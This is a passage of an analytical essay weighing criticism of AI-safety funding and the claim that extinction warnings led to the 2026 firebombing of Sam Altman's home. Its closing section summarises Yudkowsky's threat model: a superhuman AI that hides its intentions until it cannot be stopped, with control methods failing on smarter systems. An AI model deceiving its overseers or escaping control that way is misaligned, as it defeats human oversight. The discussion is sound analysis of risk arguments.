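The largest funder describes itself quite differently than Tan does. The same member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team wrote in late 2024 that AI was a minority of the organization's work and that it had given far more to global health and development. Its AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies themselves. They were unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them, so most of their AI money went to training people and to basic research, such as Epoch AI's studies of trends in the field.

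But the writer was not neutral, and thought that the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and needed substantial regulation. The writer also said that Open Philanthropy paid a wide range of groups to develop and promote policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones. A funder can influence politics a great deal by choosing whom to pay, even if it never endorses a bill.

Some people within EA think Open Philanthropy is too timid. One donor complained in 2024 that it seemed unwilling to fund any policy group that openly put extinction risk first or worked against AI companies. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety suggest that the donor was exaggerating, but the complaint is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a single funder supports everyone from university laboratories to PauseAI.

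Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The only totals at hand come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site that may be unreliable. It lists $141 million since 2019, including about $34 million in 2025, of which 86 percent went to AI safety. Tallinn also sits on the board of FLI and has donated to it, so the funders and the groups they fund do overlap.

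Much larger sums may come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. Longterm Wiki puts the likely EA-aligned giving from Anthropic at $27–76 billion. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to EA, expected "well over $100 billion" in charitable money from Anthropic and OpenAI together if they go public at prices above their latest valuations. These forecasts depend on shares that mostly haven't been sold yet, but even the lowest is far more than the total Weiss-Blatt has counted.

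That prospect worries some effective altruists. In 2026, one of them compared it to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the scientists honest, but the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. Even without orders from Anthropic, donors who work there would tend to favor research that fits the company's plans, and groups that want it to slow down or stop would get less money. As a test of the theory, the writer predicted that within five years Anthropic shares would supply more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. Money from governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, could prevent this.

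If the writer is right, the incentive Tan describes partly reverses, because a safety group that depends on Anthropic shares for its funding has a reason to say publicly that Anthropic, at least, is fine.

### Money against regulation

In late 2023 the economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the money in Washington's AI debate was "overwhelmingly lopsided". He said many people in technology disagreed with effective altruism but had no funding or organizations to answer it.

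Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, had announced $100 million by October 2025, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. This one supports federal rules for AI instead of state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Ron Conway, as Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. The super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Of the 28 candidates it had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries.

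A second group, Innovation Council Action, claimed to have $100 million to spend supporting President Trump's AI agenda, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported that little had come of it almost three months after its launch. AI companies and their executives had already committed nearly $200 million to the 2026 elections before the group launched, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

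Some of this money supports regulation, including the $20 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That was less than Leading the Future alone had announced the previous October. The half billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt first counted averages about $50 million a year, including money for research, while industry donors were ready to spend several times that on one election.

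This doesn't make Tan's figures wrong, but suspicion about funding applies to both camps. Anyone who discounts FLI's warnings because of Buterin's coins should also discount Leading the Future's reassurances because of Andreessen's shares.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) makes a similar case about the criticism of AI safety on X. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked right after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action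 and Andreessen Horowitz.

The analysis is useful for showing who was posting, but it is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for critics but did not run the same search on people spreading Coxon's warning. A thread that spread as widely as Coxon's would have set off a burst of replies even without coordination. Some of the busiest accounts had no known industry ties, as Johnston acknowledged, and a few belonged to people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. He also granted that well-funded groups are trying hard to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve skepticism. His analysis covers the reaction to Coxon as a whole and does not support conclusions about Tan's motives.

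## The claim that extinction warnings lead to violence

At about 3:30 in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. The fire injured no one. Soon afterwards police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the essay published under Tan's name, calls the attack "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology. This is his most serious claim, and good evidence supports part of it.

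### The attack and the court case

Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he went from Altman's home to OpenAI, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". It advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. He had also written about "our impending extinction", according to the complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

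He faces two federal charges, one of which carries five to 20 years in prison, and eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, as Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had suffered from psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Judge Kenneth Wine acknowledged that the defendant might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in jail as a danger to the public, citing his long preparations.

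Police have also looked into whether he had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout.

On 8 July, a judge set a preliminary hearing in the case for 19 August. The court also heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyers were not pursuing diversion at that point, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

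### From warnings to a firebomb

In the essay's account, leaders such as Eliezer Yudkowsky tell the public that superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Newspapers print this because it attracts readers, and politicians repeat it because fear helps them regulate and raise money. This gives a fringe belief credibility it could never have gained alone. A young man then takes it at face value and decides that killing Altman would be self-defense on behalf of humanity. The essay concludes that anyone could have foreseen this, so the people who wrote, funded and published the warnings must "own what it produces".

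The document that police found and the suspect's online posts are strong evidence that fear of extinction was his stated reason. Tan's essay quotes a Substack post from January 2026 in which Moreno-Gama called extinction "nearly certain" and wrote that "we must deal with the threat first and ask questions later". A month earlier he had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book on PauseAI's Discord server, an online chat forum.

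Moreno-Gama also had another influence. He had talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, so Moreno-Gama's model for attacking an executive came from a case about health insurance.

The essay offers less support for its claim that "major publications" gave Moreno-Gama his worldview. The influences it documents are a book and a chat server. He joined the server around April 2024, well before the book's release in September 2025 brought its authors a lot of press coverage. The press also did not simply repeat the book's thesis. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the thesis "unproven" and said that it depends on three open questions.

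### Airstrikes and burning laboratories

The essay's main example of violent rhetoric is that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". This refers to his 2023 TIME article, which proposed an international moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. Governments would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement began building a forbidden computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

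Yudkowsky was describing what states should do to enforce a treaty, but the essay leaves out the states and the treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply written after the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) says he meant force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind a tax law. A government that knows the rule can avoid the missile strike by not building the data center. He contrasts such force with "some guy with a truck bomb".

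The distinction is real, but the comparison with tax law makes his proposal seem milder than it is. Taxpayers live under the government that taxes them, but a country that never signed the treaty has accepted no such authority, and bombing it would be an act of war. The essay's other charge, that Yudkowsky preferred the risk of nuclear war to a completed training run, is also close to what he wrote, since the TIME article ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Readers may reasonably find that alarming, but it is a position on foreign policy and doesn't give private citizens permission to commit arson.

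Yudkowsky has been less careful when speaking. He says the claim that he proposed "nuking datacenters" is a fabrication, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quoted an unscripted remark in which he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. Another commenter posted his later retraction, in which he said the remark "wasn't good to say" and apologized.

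A second quotation would be much more damaging. According to the essay, the Center for AI Safety's national spokesperson told people on film to go to AI laboratories around the country and "burn them down". Unlike the first quotation, this one can't be explained by a treaty. But the essay leaves out the speaker's name, the occasion and the center's response. The response matters a good deal because the charge is against a movement. Dismissing the speaker would show an organization enforcing a limit, while Tan's case would be stronger than the essay makes it if the center did nothing.

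### Moreno-Gama's place in PauseAI

The essay calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member who held "six community roles". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had "no role" in the organization, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. He had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years.

Both accounts could be literally true. On Discord, a "role" is a tag on a user's account. It can give the user a moderator's powers, but it can also just show their country or interests, and many servers let people pick their own. The essay doesn't identify the six roles, so it hasn't shown that they were "credentialed community roles," as it later calls them.

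In a message on 3 December 2025, he wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported. The server was for organizing protests, so this could equally have been a call to attend one, though it looks ominous in hindsight. PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, and that its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him, but it doesn't say which one. The essay does not mention the warning.

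The essay is partly right that PauseAI deleted his messages after the attack. PauseAI admits that a moderator began removing them, as was standard when banning a user, but says that colleagues stopped this once they realized the messages might matter to an investigation. The essay also alleges that moderators once deleted another user's post warning about violent rhetoric on the server. That allegation is more serious because it concerns what the group did before anyone had been attacked, and PauseAI's statement doesn't address it.

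### Whether Yudkowsky's restraint is "strategic, not moral"

A journalist asked Yudkowsky why, if AI is so dangerous, he wasn't attacking data centers himself. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the journalist, on reading a headline about such an attack, would conclude that AI had been stopped and everyone was safe. If not, he said, the journalist already knew that an attack wouldn't work. The essay points out that Yudkowsky didn't say violence is wrong, and infers that his restraint is "strategic, not moral".

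This is a fair description of that one answer. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes the same argument at length. It says that a company would replace an executive who disappeared, and that if a company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 percent of humanity. The piece compares this to a parent whose child has cancer, since killing puppies would not cure the child however desperate the parent was.

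He writes that he relies on this argument because some readers would not be convinced by the reply that people in his movement have morals, whereas "It would not work" is an answer for everybody. Elsewhere in the piece he wishes Altman no "fire in the night", and he ends by hoping to save everyone, "Sam Altman too". According to a LessWrong commenter, when people on Twitter asked whether he thought terrorism would be justified if it did work, he denied having said so and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". This report is secondhand, but it directly contradicts Tan's inference.

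Tan has a point about the audience. The argument that violence is futile will persuade only readers who accept its facts, and some of Yudkowsky's own readers disputed them. One commenter cited the American revolutionaries as people who took up arms and won. Another described a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause, while violent protest had no clear effect either way, which doesn't show that violence backfires. A third wrote that nobody should expect or even hope that clear-thinking people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. A reader who believes this needs to hear that murder is wrong whether or not it works.

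Others in the movement did say it that way. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published on the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". The essay nevertheless describes an "unspoken agreement" among doomers that Moreno-Gama's real mistake was his timing. It gives no example of this agreement, which is difficult to check because it is unspoken.

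The essay also faults Nate Soares for tweeting, on the night of the attack, that Altman was "doing terrible stuff." It doesn't say whether he posted this before the attack, which would make the timing a coincidence, or after, which would make the tweet callous. Either way, Soares didn't ask anyone to do anything in the quoted words.

### Who was answering whom

These replies mostly answer the general charge rather than Tan. PauseAI addresses "a handful of commentators" who used the attack to discredit AI safety, and Yudkowsky writes about "accelerationists" and opponents of AI regulation. Neither mentions Tan. Liron Shapira, a safety advocate who hosts debates on AI, defended Yudkowsky's TIME article against the engineer John Alioto, who had called it violent rhetoric.

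Stop AI denied any involvement and said it "seeks to protect human life", according to The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. The article makes much the same accusation as Tan but argues it more carefully. It accepts that the condemnations seem sincere but says a logical problem remains, because if extinction is at stake and acts are judged by their consequences, it is unclear what would rule out violence once petitions and laws have failed.

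Yudkowsky answers that violence would still fail. He also complains that some accelerationists had been taunting doomers online for not being violent, both before and after the attack, though he was careful to call them "bad apples and not a bad barrel". His complaint is somewhat relevant to Tan's essay too, because if words can push an unstable person into violence, it seems unwise to tell frightened people that their beliefs logically require violence.

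### How predictable was it?

In the *Politico* poll described earlier, 63 percent of Americans, which would be more than 160 million adults, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most of them presumably hold the belief loosely. If only a million were as certain as Moreno-Gama was, and one of them attacked somebody in a given year, the belief would be almost useless for predicting whether any particular believer would attack somebody.

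But a rate of one in a million still produces an attack every year, so in this sense Tan is right that violence was foreseeable. Violence is also foreseeable from any other grievance shared by enough people. To show that extinction warnings are unusually dangerous, the essay would have to show that firm believers turn violent more often than people who are equally angry about, say, immigration or health insurance. It offers two other incidents instead of making that comparison.

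One is a shooting in Indianapolis earlier the same week. Someone fired 13 rounds into city councilman Ron Gibson's front door while his eight-year-old son was inside, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had just voted to approve a data center despite strong local opposition. Freethought Blogs' *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* noted that little was known about the shooter's politics, and the essay itself says the house was shot up "over a data center vote". Neither account connects the shooting with fear of extinction.

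People have other reasons to oppose a data center, such as electricity bills, water and noise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that polls found Americans' pessimism about AI generally came from more immediate worries, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. Yudkowsky's reasoning would even count against the shooting, because he thinks keeping data centers out of one city does nothing to prevent extinction.

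The other incident fits Tan's claim better. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal message said that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The essay calls him a former member. This links a group that warns of extinction to possible violence, but the link rests on an allegation about what one man intended, and the essay reports no attack.

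The essay says these are "not random acts of madness". But if Moreno-Gama's lawyers are right about his psychosis, illness may explain why he acted when so many other readers of the same book did not. The book could still have influenced him, since the content of a delusion usually comes from somewhere.

### Calling developers murderers

Tan's case is strongest against accusations of murder, rather than extinction warnings in general. The essay quotes Stop AI as saying its protests were meant to slow OpenAI in its "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Most people think it is right to use force against someone who is committing murder if nothing else will stop him, so anyone who takes the accusation literally has a reason to see an attack on Altman as self-defense.

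There is a precedent in the abortion debate, where opponents have long called abortion murder. Nearly all of them stay within the law, but a few have killed doctors, and some of the killers said they were protecting the unborn. The killings don't settle whether abortion is wrong, but they suggest that calling it murder can cause harm that a milder word would not. After the attack on Altman, Jenkins, the district attorney, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

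Safety advocates could accept this without giving up anything important. "Altman is taking an unacceptable risk with other people's lives" expresses the same fear as "Altman is attempting murder", but is more accurate, because murder requires intent and nobody seriously thinks Altman wants to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky accepts that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but thinks a civic movement owes little more than that. He argues that mental illness is so common that some follower of any large cause will eventually do something terrible. If a society stopped discussing a danger for that reason, he says, it would let its least stable members decide what everyone else may say. This is a good argument against silence but a weaker defense of the word "murder", because the movement could drop the word and continue to warn.

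PauseAI argues that organized, peaceful protest makes violence less likely because desperate people would otherwise act alone. Moreno-Gama's case fits that theory about as well as it fits Tan's. Two years on PauseAI's server evidently didn't restrain him, but he never attended an event or took part in a campaign.

### The argument the essay does not answer

The essay calls the warnings "sensationalist, eliminationist rhetoric dressed up in academic language". It says AI developers are building tools that are transforming medicine and science. It does not identify an error in the reasoning behind the warnings.

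Yudkowsky set out that reasoning after the attack. He says engineers make a modern AI by writing a program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by designing it piece by piece, so it does things nobody chose or fully understands. These systems are rapidly becoming more capable and may start improving their successors. Methods that control a weak system may fail on one much smarter than people. Engineers normally find such failures by trial and error, but with a superhuman system they might not get a second try, because it could hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. He concludes that building one with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

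Critics could dispute Yudkowsky's argument on several grounds. Dangerous systems might fail in small, visible ways first, which would allow for trial and error after all. Weaker AIs might be able to reliably supervise stronger ones. The step from "hard to control" to "kills everyone" may need far more support than he gives it. But the usefulness of today's tools is not an objection, because he is talking about future systems, and a technology can cure diseases for years before it becomes dangerous.

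Violence inspired by extinction warnings would not show that the warnings are false, however many attacks there were. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory is poisoning a town's water, and a reader sets fire to the manager's house. The fire may show that the newspaper should have chosen its words more carefully, but someone would still have to test the water to find out whether the report was true. Yudkowsky mocks the opposite view by imagining that the laws of physics check whether a fact could be used to justify violence and, if so, prevent it from being a fact.

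The essay assumes that the danger is imaginary, though it never explicitly claims that the attack disproves it. Its verdict on who is to blame depends on that assumption. If the warnings are baseless, the people who spread them frightened a young man for nothing. But if there is even a 10 percent chance that the warnings are right, keeping quiet would also put lives at risk, and the essay would have to weigh that against the risk of another attack like Moreno-Gama's.
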